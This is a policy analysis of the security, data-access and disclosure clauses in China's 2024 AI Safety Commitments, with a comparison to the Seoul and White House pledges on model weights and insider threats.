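# Security and access promises in China's AI Safety Commitments, and what the signatories have shown

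## What are the AI Safety Commitments, and who signed them?

The AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, "the Commitments") are six voluntary pledges about how companies develop and run AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to the government, issued them. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them in December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Two of the pledges concern computer security: one covers data, and the other covers the software and hardware on which AI systems run. The English text, AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), does not mention employees or model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

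### The organisations behind the text

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees China's telecoms and technology industries. It has an influential think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT's experts contribute to policy and legislation and often publish articles that set out the ministry's view, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes. CAICT also tests AI products. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax, four later signatories of the Commitments. Several experts interviewed for the survey said commercial incentives are an important reason to take part in the tests, since a company can show its score to customers.

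AIIA dates from 2017, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites a 2021 count of more than 500 members, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. CAICT, a ministry think tank, leads the alliance and runs its secretariat. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, according to a CAICT statement that the security news site Secrss carried as *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). The Commitments are an industry pledge in the sense that companies signed them, but CAICT writes in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that it researched and drafted them and released them through AIIA.

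AIIA had tried something similar on 31 May 2019, when it released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry and invited comments from members and the public for a month.

The source of the idea for the 2024 text is less certain. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that it was directly inspired by the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before that summit, but Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models to sign there. Singer bases his argument on the resemblance between the two documents, which share some identical language. He also sees a pattern of China launching a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining the international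 one.

This is plausible, but it is an inference from the wording. CAICT describes both pledges in the same passage of its 2026 report and does not say that one was based on the other. It had also started collecting material before the Seoul summit. In March 2024, CAICT and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, jointly called for examples of good practice in managing frontier risks, including security controls.

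Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) dates the signing of the commitments to 24 December 2024. CAICT's own report gives only the month, which is consistent with that date. The AGORA database of AI policy documents, which hosts the English text, lists 1 December 2024 as the date of both proposal and enactment, but this looks like a placeholder for the month.

### The first seventeen signatories

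The English list uses registered company names, some translated so literally that a reader may not recognise the firm. DeepSeek, for instance, is listed as "DeepQuest".

| Familiar name | Name in the English list (shortened) | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Alibaba (China) | E-commerce, cloud, Qwen models |
| Baidu | Beijing Baidu Network Technology | Search, Ernie models |
| ByteDance's cloud arm | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | Cloud and AI services |
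| Megvii | Beijing Megvii Technology | Computer vision |
| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology | Language models |
| DeepSeek | Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research | Language models |
| Zhipu AI | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology | Language models |
| 4Paradigm | Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology | AI software for businesses |
| Huawei | Huawei Technologies | Telecoms equipment, chips, cloud |
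| iFlytek | iFlytek | Speech recognition, language models |
| Ant Group | Ant Technology Group | Payments and finance |
| 360 | 360 Security Technology | Cybersecurity |
| SenseTime | Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology | Computer vision, language models |
| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology | Language models |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | Messaging, games, Hunyuan models |
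| China Telecom's AI subsidiary | China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology | AI for a state telecoms carrier |
| China Mobile | China Mobile Communications Group | State telecoms carrier |

ByteDance is listed under the legal name of its cloud subsidiary, and the commitments have no clause extending a subsidiary's promise to its parent or sister companies.

Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, is missing from the list. Its absence was conspicuous even then, since Singer names Moonshot alongside DeepSeek as a developer of reasoning models that could compete with OpenAI's o1. A chief executive's public concern about AI risk does not predict signing very well either. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes a June 2024 conference at which the heads of four leading start-ups, Baichuan, Moonshot, Zhipu and ModelBest, gave their views on AI safety. Only Zhipu is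 among the first seventeen signatories. The number of signatories had grown to 22 by January 2026, according to CAICT.

### The six pledges and their status

In brief, each signatory promises to:

1. appoint a leader and a team for AI safety and security, and manage risks from development through to deployment;
2. test its models before releasing or updating them, with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
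3. protect its training data and its operational data, which is the data it handles in running a service, such as user chats and uploaded files;
4. secure the infrastructure on which its AI systems run, and prepare for incidents;
5. disclose its safety measures, and tell the public what its models can do and where they fall short;
6. research the risks of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

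The Commitments are voluntary. In the preamble, the companies describe them as industry self-regulation and as their code of conduct, and accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but they do not specify who those stakeholders are or what they may inspect. The text provides for no auditor, sets no deadline or expiry date, and includes no penalty for a company that breaks its word, not even removal from the list. By contrast, the American companies that joined the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) said they intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

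CAICT did follow up outside the text. It asked signatories to send it details of their implementation by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety evaluations, so that it could compile good practices for the industry. Concordia AI sees this as a sign of serious intent, but notes that the Commitments lack binding enforcement. Concordia AI knows the subject well, but it was CAICT's partner in the 2024 call for good practice, so it is not an entirely detached observer. CAICT was also requesting examples rather than inspecting companies. In its January 2026 report, it still listed tests to confirm that companies' disclosures are true as something industry could do in future.

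Singer thinks the ministry's backing gives the promises more weight than a private pledge would have. He points out that AIIA's joint pledge, together with recommendations from its working groups in 2019 and 2020, formed the basis for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects the new commitments to lead to regulation too has a reason to prepare early.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, not the ministry behind the Commitments, is the main gatekeeper for AI products in China. It must review a generative AI service before a company can offer it to the public, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies it as the body most likely to block a model over safety concerns. The Commitments give it no role. A signatory that neglects the Commitments may annoy a ministry it has other business with, but the Commitments themselves do not put its licence to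 operate at risk.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean both safety (the prevention of harm) and security (resistance to attack). English translations vary, including official ones. New America wrote "secure/safe" in its version of the 2019 pledge. The English title of the Commitments has only "Safety", while the seven-point version of July 2025 (the 2025 Framework) has "Security and Safety", though the Chinese word is the same in both. In July 2024, a major Communist Party meeting called for oversight of AI *anquan*. Concordia AI observed that the official English translation used "safety", whereas translations of some earlier documents had used "security".

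*Anquan* also has a political sense. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, writes that when the party calls for AI to be *anquan*, reliable, and controllable, it has historically meant mainly national security and sovereign control over the technology.

The ambiguity makes the promises harder to check. Under the first pledge, each company sets up a team for AI *anquan*. One company might assign the job to people who stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers, another to people who stop intruders from copying files, and both could report that they have an *anquan* team. CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for models, covers content, data security and ethics under a single heading. A high score on a test of that kind is little evidence of whether the company's servers are well guarded. For each clause, and for each disclosure a company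 makes under it, a reader has to work out what is being protected and from whom.

### What an AI developer has to protect

In the security sense of the word, an AI company has roughly five kinds of asset to look after:

- The weights of models that it has not released, or that it offers only as an online service. Whoever copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without the company's permission, and the company has no way to call the copy back.
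- Training code and the records of training runs, including failed experiments. They would spare a competitor much of the trial and error.
- User data and logs. People paste contracts, medical questions and source code into chatbots, and the technical logs of a service may contain the same text as the chats.
- Credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another. A thief with a valid key looks like a legitimate user, so one leaked key may open up everything else on this list.
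- The servers that train and run the models. An attacker who controls one can read what passes through it, tamper with the model's answers or take the service offline.

The last item can go wrong without a sophisticated attack. CAICT cites Ollama, a popular tool that lets organisations run open models on their own machines. When organisations used it to run DeepSeek's models, its default settings opened a network port without checking who was connecting, so an outsider could reach the service and extract sensitive material. The weakness was in Ollama's configuration on the users' machines and did not involve DeepSeek's own systems.

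Both outsiders and insiders threaten these assets. An outside attacker first has to get in, by finding an exposed server, exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password. An insider is an employee, intern or contractor who already has legitimate access and misuses it or is careless with it. Perimeter defences do little against insiders, but controls inside the company work against both groups, because an outsider with a stolen staff account has the same access as its owner.

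The most basic of these controls is access control, the rules and technical checks that determine who may read, copy or change something. The system first verifies a user's identity (authentication), then checks what that user is allowed to do (authorisation). Good practice is to give people only the access their jobs require, known as least privilege. CAICT recommends least privilege for cloud systems that run AI, along with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

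Usage logging records who opened or copied what, and when. It makes a theft easier to detect and investigate but does not stop it, and it helps only if somebody reads the logs and the thief cannot delete them. Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree to the most sensitive actions, such as copying weights out of secure storage. This prevents a lone insider, or an outsider with a single stolen account, from completing the theft, though two colluding employees still can. Because the extra step slows legitimate work, companies tend to reserve it for a few critical operations.

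When a company publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do, it no longer has to keep those weights secret, but it needs to protect its user data, credentials, servers, training code and unreleased models as much as before. It also has to guard the published files against tampering, since everyone who downloads an altered copy will run it.

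## What does the text promise about security and access?

The Commitments name two of the five kinds of asset that an AI developer has to protect: user data, in Commitment III, and the servers that run AI systems, in Commitment IV. They do not mention unreleased weights, training code or credentials. The only promise about access control is in Commitment III and applies to operational data. Commitments I and V add a responsible leader, precautions for open-source releases and a duty to disclose.

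AIIA published the English text, but some of the questions below depend on the Chinese wording. The Chinese phrases in this section come from CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the revised version that a research network including CAICT launched in both languages in July 2025. The English pledges on data and infrastructure differ by only a few words between the 2024 and 2025 versions, so the Chinese phrases are probably close to the 2024 wording, though perhaps not identical.

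The company makes the promise in every clause, and no clause places a duty on an individual employee, a supplier or a regulator.

| Pledge | What the company promises | Asset | Threat | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Name a leader and set up a team | None in particular | Unspecified | Whether the company has published a name |
| I | Take suitable measures for open-source projects | Published models and code | Unspecified | The released files |
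| III | Detect and deal with poisoned data | Training data | Anyone who tampers with it | Very little |
| III | Encrypt data and control access | Operational data | Anyone without authorisation | Failures, such as an open database |
| III | Stop models from giving out protected data | Operational data | The model, and users who trick it | The model's answers |
| IV | Monitor and protect software and hardware | Deployed AI systems | Unspecified | Servers visible from the internet |
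| IV | Run regular penetration tests | Infrastructure | Simulated attackers | Nothing, unless the company publishes results |
| IV | Prepare for incidents | Infrastructure | Unspecified | The company's conduct after a known incident |
| V | Disclose governance measures | None in particular | None | Whether a disclosure exists, but not whether it is true |

Outsiders can test two of these promises directly. They can question a model to see whether it gives out other people's data, and they can download an open-source release and examine the files. They can check most of the others only when the company publishes information or when a safeguard fails, as when researchers found a DeepSeek database open to the internet in January 2025.

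### Commitment III: data and access

In Commitment III, companies promise to detect and promptly deal with poisoning of training data, in which someone adds false or malicious examples to corrupt the model. They also promise to protect operational data with encryption and access controls.

A general promise to adopt data security policies and technical measures covers both kinds, so a company that left its training data on an open server could hardly claim to have kept this promise. But the Commitments contain no specific promise to limit who may read or copy training data, although CAICT recommended such limits the same month. Its report on AI risk governance, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), advised developers to create a trusted environment during training so that unauthorised people and organisations could not reach the data.

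The access promise lists three things to protect within operational data: business secrets, user privacy and material that users upload. The uploaded material is a "user-uploaded database" in the 2024 English version and a "user-uploaded knowledge base" in the 2025 version. "Knowledge base" is the better translation of the Chinese term in the later text, 知识库, which in AI products usually means a collection of documents that a chatbot searches for its answers. The item is therefore narrower than "database" suggests, since it covers files that a customer hands over but not the company's own databases.

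Companies promise that access to all three is "restricted to authorized use only". The text does not specify who authorises that use. If it is the user, an employee who wants to read a customer's chats needs that customer's consent, though the company may obtain it through its terms of service. If it is the company, it could authorise every engineer to search all user chats and still comply. A promise of least privilege, which limits employees to the access their work requires, would have ruled this out.

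The clause is also unclear about whom it restricts. Intruders, other users and employees could all reach operational data, and the model may repeat it in an answer. The clause expressly covers the model's answers. Its wording about people is general and makes no exception for staff, so on a plain reading it bars employees without permission as well as intruders.

CAICT's example of access control over data suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of users. Its January 2026 report describes a question-answering system that manages each user's documents in detail and answers strictly according to that user's permissions. This keeps one customer from seeing another's files, but would not by itself stop an administrator from opening them all. The example was published a year after the clause and cannot define it, but it shows that a company could point to the separation of customers as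 its access control, and that CAICT would probably recognise it as such.

In several places the Chinese promises less than the English, or something slightly different:

- "Encrypt operational data" is 加密存储 in Chinese, which means encrypted storage. That covers data on a disk, but not data travelling between servers.
- "Ensuring" the accuracy of training data is 把控, which is closer to "keeping control of".
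- The "unauthorized outputs" that companies promise to prevent are 非法输出, literally "illegal output". The difference may be small, since Chinese technical writing also uses 非法 loosely for anything unauthorised.
- "Restricted to authorized use" is 仅在授权下访问, "accessed only with authorisation".

The last of these matters most for insiders. The English wording could cover an employee who misuses a file they have permission to open, while the Chinese wording concerns only access and does not obviously limit what an authorised person does after opening the file.

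### Commitment IV: what counts as deployment?

Under Commitment IV, companies promise to monitor and protect the software and hardware "used in AI system deployments", run penetration tests, and prepare for incidents. Deployment normally means making a finished model available to users. Before that, a company trains the model on servers that may be separate from those that serve the public, and these training servers are likely to hold unreleased weights. If the promise covers only deployment, it leaves out some of the machines that a thief would most want to reach.

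The wording supports this narrow reading well. Commitment I refers to the "entire AI development and deployment life cycle", so the drafters distinguished between the two stages and could have used the longer phrase here if they had meant both. CAICT draws the same distinction in its 2024 report, which recommends different precautions for development, training, testing and deployment, and in its 2026 report, which has separate chapters on developing models and deploying systems.

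The clause could also be read more broadly. Only the sentence on monitoring mentions deployment. The heading refers to infrastructure in general, and the penetration tests are meant to find weaknesses "in the infrastructure" (the Chinese is 环境中, "in the environment"). CAICT also does not keep strictly to its own categories. Its 2026 chapter on deployment describes how iFlytek audits the code of its model training platform and runs penetration tests on it, looking among other things for ways to exceed one's permissions. In 2024, CAICT had also warned that attackers could plant backdoors (hidden means of access) in the computing equipment, networks and software used for training.

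A company that monitors only its public service probably meets the literal terms of the monitoring promise, but one that leaves its training cluster out of its penetration tests has a weaker case for compliance.

The penetration tests are to be "regular and dynamic", but the text sets no interval, so a yearly test and a weekly one would both qualify. The testers may be the company's own staff. Companies promise to "identify and report" vulnerabilities without specifying who receives the report, so an internal memo could qualify. They also promise to assess the resulting risks, but Commitment IV contains no express promise to fix what the testers find.

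The text does not require tests that start from an ordinary employee's account, which would show how far an insider could go. Tests that start outside the network show how an intruder might get in.

The promise on incident response is more concrete. It covers emergency procedures, "clear accountability assignments" and improvements afterwards. (The Chinese for the second item is 责任分配, "allocation of responsibility", without "clear".) An auditor could check in an afternoon whether a company has a document that assigns these roles. But companies do not promise to tell users that their data has leaked, or to notify a regulator, so any such duty has to come from Chinese law.

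### Commitments I and V: a leader, open-source releases and disclosure

Commitment I calls for a leader responsible for *anquan*. This is useful for security because somebody has to answer for a failure. However, the text does not set the leader's rank, give the leader authority over research teams, or require the company to publish the leader's name.

This can be a problem, according to CAICT's 2026 report, because one business department in a large company is usually responsible for AI *anquan* but has trouble coordinating the IT, research and legal departments that are also involved in managing it. A leader who comes from content moderation, for example, may have no control over who logs in to the training cluster.

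Each company also sets its own risk baselines, which are "realistic" in the English text and 符合实际需求 ("in line with actual needs") in the Chinese. Under either wording, the company decides what level of protection it needs and then measures itself against that level.

The only promise about open source is "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Chinese text begins with 开源时, "when open-sourcing", which ties the duty more closely to release than the English does. Singer singles out this line as a difference from the Seoul Commitments and notes that Chinese products such as DeepSeek's are especially competitive in open source.

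The promise could be valuable for security. CAICT's 2024 report cites flaws disclosed that October in several open-source AI projects, including LocalAI and Lunary. Some of the flaws could let an attacker run code remotely or steal information. A careful company might check its release for such flaws, remove any stray passwords from the code, and publish a checksum, a short string calculated from a file that lets people confirm nobody has altered their copy. But *anquan* is ambiguous here too, so a company could instead test only whether the model gives dangerous answers. In either case, the promise covers models that the company has decided to publish, so it does not help keep an unreleased model secret.

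Under Commitment V, companies promise to disclose their governance measures proactively. These disclosures are the main way for outsiders to learn about a company's encryption, access rules or penetration tests. The text does not specify how detailed they must be or how often companies must update them, so a web page stating that the company has an access control policy would arguably be enough. Companies do not promise to disclose incidents or the results of failed tests.

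Commitment II adds little on this subject, since its tests probe how a model behaves before release.

### What the text leaves out

Singer describes the Commitments as having a more comprehensive set of security requirements for data and infrastructure than the Seoul Commitments. That is fair as a description of the range of topics. But the text omits most of the controls that would make it harder for someone inside a company to take a model or user data:

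- **Model weights.** The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) name unreleased weights as something to protect; the Chinese text does not.
- **Insiders.** No clause mentions employees, interns or contractors as a possible threat.
- **Employee vetting.** Companies do not promise background checks, or to withdraw a person's access when that person changes jobs or leaves.
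- **Usage logs.** The monitoring in Commitment IV concerns software and hardware. A monitoring system may well record who opened which file, but companies do not promise to keep such records or to read them.
- **Two-person approval.** One person acting alone may carry out any operation.
- **Outside audit and deadlines.** The text has neither. Commitment II does tie model testing to a definite event, the release or update of a model, but the security clauses have only "regular" and "promptly".
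- **Suppliers.** In its 2024 report, CAICT advised companies to assess whoever provides their software, hardware and data. The Commitments include no such promise.

Before the companies signed, CAICT had recommended in a 2024 report encrypting a model's core parameters and weights to guard against theft. The drafters therefore knew of both the risk and a remedy, but included neither in the pledge.

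The signatories have not explained these omissions. One possible reason is that each pledge is only a paragraph long. Another is that several signatories publish the weights of their best-known models, so a promise to guard weights would have needed an exception. Neither reason fully explains why the text doesn't mention insiders, who can misuse user chats as well as weights. A company may have all of these controls without having promised them.

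### Could "business secrets" include a company's own models?

The one serious argument that the Commitments do protect weights rests on the words "business secrets" in Commitment III. The original Chinese, 商业秘密, is the standard legal term for trade secrets.

"Trade secret" is a broad legal term in China. The country's market regulator issued new trade secret regulations in February 2026. *China issues new Trade Secret Protection Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Allen & Gledhill, summarises their definition as technical, business and other commercial information that is not publicly known. Under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the information must also have commercial value, and its owner must have taken steps to keep it confidential. Unreleased model weights and private training code can easily meet these conditions.

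CAICT itself has used the term "trade secrets" (商业秘密) to cover model weights. Its 2024 report warns that thieves could steal or copy a model's structure and weights, leading to the loss of intellectual property and trade secrets. If weights are trade secrets, the companies' promise to allow access to trade secrets only with authorisation is also a promise to control access to weights.

The new regulations give the argument little support. They explicitly extend protection to data and algorithms (Cheng, 2026, *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*), but they took effect only on 1 June 2026, about a year and a half after the first companies signed, so they are poor evidence of what those companies meant. CAICT's report from the month of the signing is much better evidence, and as a whole it weighs against the argument.

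The report sorts technical risks into four groups (data, algorithms and models, software, and infrastructure) and puts stolen weights under algorithms and models. Commitment III is about data, and the sentence that mentions "business secrets" begins with operational data (业务数据, literally "business data"). A broad reading of that phrase might include a company's own contracts and sales figures, but weights are a product of training, and it would be odd to call them data that the company handles in running its service.

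On the same page, CAICT uses 商业秘密 again when it warns that people and organisations may expose business secrets and personal privacy by entering unsuitable material into an AI system. Here the secrets belong to the users. Commitment III also places business secrets next to user privacy, followed by the files that users upload, so the natural reading is that all three come from customers.

The rest of the sentence supports this reading, but only in Chinese. The English covers access and the model's outputs in separate sentences. The Chinese covers both in one sentence, with a single list: business secrets, user privacy and uploaded knowledge bases are to be accessed only with authorisation and not illegally output by the AI model (不被人工智能模型非法输出). The rule on output makes more sense for customers' data than for model weights, because a chatbot can easily repeat a confidential contract that a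 customer has uploaded but does not normally output its own weights.

The narrower reading is therefore more likely. "Business secrets" mainly means confidential material that customers entrust to the service, plus any of the company's own secrets stored with it. The clause could cover some training code this way, for instance if staff load it into a document collection that an AI assistant searches. It probably does not cover weights in a training cluster.

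Even if the broader reading were right, trade secret law would not supply the missing controls. It penalizes people who misuse a secret. According to China IP Law Update's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026), the 2026 regulations allow injunctions and fines of up to 5 million yuan. The regulator's Chinese text only encourages owners of secrets to strengthen their internal controls. A company that adopted the legal meaning would know which information to protect, but it would still have to decide who may copy a model and who has to approve the copying.

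### Example: an engineer copies an unreleased model

Suppose an engineer at a signatory company works on an unreleased model and has permission to open its weights. She copies them from the training cluster to a personal drive and takes it home. She has very likely broken her contract, and possibly trade secret law. Only her employer signed the Commitments, though, so the question is whether the company has broken a promise.

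Commitment III probably does not apply, since weights are not operational data. Even if one accepts the broader reading of "business secrets", the engineer had permission to open the file. Under the English wording, making a private copy is hardly "authorized use", and a company that did nothing to prevent it has arguably failed to keep the commitment. Under the Chinese wording, access must be authorised, and hers was. The company could also reply that it had controls and she got around them, and that a promise to enforce access controls does not guarantee that nobody will defeat them.

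Under Commitment IV, the company's duty to monitor depends on where she found the file. The company has promised to monitor servers that run a public service, so having no monitoring at all on such a server would be a breach. It is doubtful that the promise also covers a training cluster. A penetration test might have revealed that ordinary staff accounts could export very large files, but only if the testers had looked for this. If the company treats the theft as an infrastructure incident, it should have a procedure to follow once it discovers the copy, and people assigned to carry it out.

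The best case against the company is under Commitment I, which covers development as well as deployment. If managers never considered that an employee might take a model, a critic could fairly argue that they failed to manage an obvious risk. The case is much weaker if they considered it and decided, by their own baseline, that the existing precautions were sufficient. Commitment V requires the company to disclose its governance measures, but not the loss of the model.

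The copying alone, then, probably breaks no clause. If the drive also contains user chats, the company may have broken one, because chats are operational data and needed access controls. An engineer's ability to take them unnoticed would be evidence that those controls were missing or weak, but not conclusive evidence if the company had authorised her to read them. A training dataset falls between these two cases, because the company has promised policies and technical measures to keep such data secure, but no specific control over which employees can copy it.

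## How does it compare with the pledge made at the Seoul summit?

The Seoul Commitments cover model weights and insiders, the two things missing from the Chinese text. In the version that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in May 2024, signatories agree to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The Seoul text contains nothing specific about user data, training data or the servers that run AI systems, which are roughly what the Chinese text covers. Only three Chinese companies have signed both pledges.

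"Unreleased" refers to the weights, not the product, so the clause covers models a company offers only as an online service as well as models still in training.

The Seoul text mentions weights again in paragraph III, which covers the safety framework that each company agreed to publish, a document setting out how it will recognise and handle severe risks from its models. Companies are to explain in the framework how they will keep those risks within limits, and the paragraph gives "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" as an example. It does not mention insiders again.

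### The White House wording

The clause comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which set out eight voluntary commitments for AI companies in July 2023. The heading of the third commitment has the same wording. The Seoul text also opens with a list of eight current best practices that match the eight American headings in order, from red-teaming to using AI on society's greatest challenges. The UK government's press release for the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), states that the pledge builds on the "US Voluntary Commitments".

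Under its heading, the American text explains what the promise requires. Companies will:

- limit access to the weights to people whose job requires it;
- set up a "robust insider threat detection program", comparable to the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets;
- store the weights, and work with them, in a suitably secure environment.

The Seoul text has the heading without this explanation. A company that signed only in Seoul has promised to invest in safeguards against insiders, but not to restrict access by job or to run a detection programme. The promise to "invest" is also easy to meet. Spending nothing would clearly break it, but a company that bought some monitoring software and never looked at the alerts could claim to have kept it.

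GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* cites 2023 warnings from Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The White House had already arranged cybersecurity briefings for AI labs. This doesn't prove that fear of China produced the clause, but it helps explain why model weights got their own commitment. Zhipu, a Chinese company, agreed to the same wording ten months later.

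### The three texts side by side

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | The Commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Training data, operational data, infrastructure |
| Threats | Cyberattack, insiders | Cyberattack, insiders | Data poisoning, unauthorised access, leaks through a model's answers |
| Main duties | Restrict access by job, detect insider threats, store weights securely | Invest in safeguards; explain security controls in a framework | Encrypt data, control access, monitor systems, run penetration tests, prepare for incidents |
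| Reports by outsiders | Reward people who report flaws | Reward people who report flaws | No promise |
| Publication | Reports on major new models, with no duty to cover weight security | A safety framework by February 2025, plus information on how the company carries it out | Governance measures, with no set document or date |
| Models covered | Generative models more powerful than any released by July 2023 | Frontier models only | AI models in general |

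Singer was right that the Chinese text is more comprehensive on data and infrastructure. The Seoul text has no counterpart to the Chinese promises on encryption, penetration tests and incident response. A Seoul signatory that left users' chats on an open server would break no specific promise about data, though it would fall short of its general promise on cybersecurity.

But the Chinese text is more comprehensive only about those two subjects. Besides protecting weights, the Seoul signatories agree to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. The Chinese text contains no such promise. This matters because outside researchers found DeepSeek's open database in January 2025.

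The Seoul promises apply to fewer models. The text defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company whose best model trails the leaders could argue that the clause on weights does not apply to it yet. Zhipu would now find that argument awkward. In August 2026 it presented its GLM-5.3 model as a rival to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). (Z.ai is the name Zhipu uses internationally.)

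The two pledges also differ in what companies have to publish. Only the Seoul text requires a specific document by a set date, namely a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. It also asks companies to be open about how they carry out their frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. Companies should share the details they withhold with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". Zhipu, for example, could reasonably keep the layout of its secure storage private and show it to Chinese officials instead. A company would find it much harder to use the exception to justify publishing no framework at all.

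### Did the Chinese drafters work from the Seoul text?

Singer thinks so because of the shared language, but much of that language predates the Seoul summit. Red-teaming, public information about a model's capabilities and limitations, research on bias, and the use of AI to address society's major problems all appear in the White House text, so CAICT could have taken them from there.

Commitment I is better evidence for his view. Its promises on risk management each have a counterpart in the Seoul text: risk assessment across the life cycle, risk thresholds, an account of mitigations, and assigned responsibilities. The White House text has very little of this. The Chinese version is weaker than Seoul's in one important way, because it states no consequence for crossing a baseline, while the Seoul signatories agree not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their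 thresholds. Still, the two texts are similar enough that the drafters probably consulted the Seoul text.

If so, they had read the clause on weights and insiders and chose not to use it.

### Why are weights and insiders missing?

There is no official explanation, but Singer offers a possible reason for a related difference, the lack of Seoul-style red lines. He suggests that China wants AI to boost its economy and that, after the crackdown on technology companies during the COVID period, the government wished to avoid looking too restrictive. This is a reasonable explanation for the lack of red lines, which could stop a product from launching, but it fits model weights less well because a company can guard an unreleased model closely without delaying any product by much.

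The business model of Chinese AI companies is a more obvious possible explanation. Many of them publish their weights, which Shen (2026) describes in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* as the basis of the country's progress. Some also defend the practice on security grounds. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued in July 2026 that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). People with this view may not consider secrecy a security measure worth promising. However, this evidence dates from a year and a half after the signing, and none of it comes from the drafters. Publishing weights also doesn't prevent a company from making the promise. The word "unreleased" in the Seoul text exempts published models, and the signatories included Zhipu and Meta, which was releasing its Llama models openly at the time.

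A second possibility is that the drafters were thinking mainly about data security, on which Chinese companies already had legal duties. The Commitments' emphasis on data fits this explanation but is only weak evidence for it, because that emphasis is part of what needs explaining.

The drafting history is the best-documented explanation. The British and South Korean hosts adopted an American list that already included model weights and insider threats, while CAICT wrote its own list and did not have to keep any particular item. This explains how the clause got into the Seoul text, but not why CAICT left it out. The open-weight explanation has gaps, but it accounts for the omission better than the others do.

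### The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul's terms

Zhipu was among the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul pledge in May 2024. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke of aligning AI with human values in a statement for the UK government's press release, but did not mention security.

Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed on 7 February 2025, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). Ten days earlier, Singer had written that more Chinese signatures at the Paris summit would help build an international consensus. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' official page was last updated on 7 February, and it shows no later Chinese signatory. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety.

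Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were among the first seventeen signatories of the Commitments. For them, the Seoul clause is a separate promise that fills part of the gap in the Chinese one. Together, the two pledges name three of the five assets an AI developer has to protect: unreleased weights, user data and servers. Neither mentions training code or credentials.

If the engineer who takes an unreleased model home on a personal drive works at DeepSeek, the company has probably broken none of its promises. Zhipu, however, has promised to invest in safeguards against such theft if the model is a frontier model. The theft alone would not show that Zhipu broke its promise, since safeguards can fail. But Zhipu could not reply that its pledge didn't cover insiders, and a critic could fairly ask how it had invested in safeguards.

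### Has any of them published a safety framework?

Zhipu and the two newcomers have apparently not fulfilled the Seoul pledge. The deadline was the Paris summit, which began on 10 February 2025. That gave Zhipu almost nine months and the newcomers three days, which was hardly realistic, but close to two years have passed since then.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps an undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes all three among the companies without a framework. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, concludes that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments.

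Zhipu has given contradictory answers about whether it has published a safety framework. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, the company said that it had published its framework and was putting it into practice. The institute repeated this in its table of Seoul signatories. In the institute's next survey, published in July 2026, Zhipu chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", and the institute changed its entry to match.

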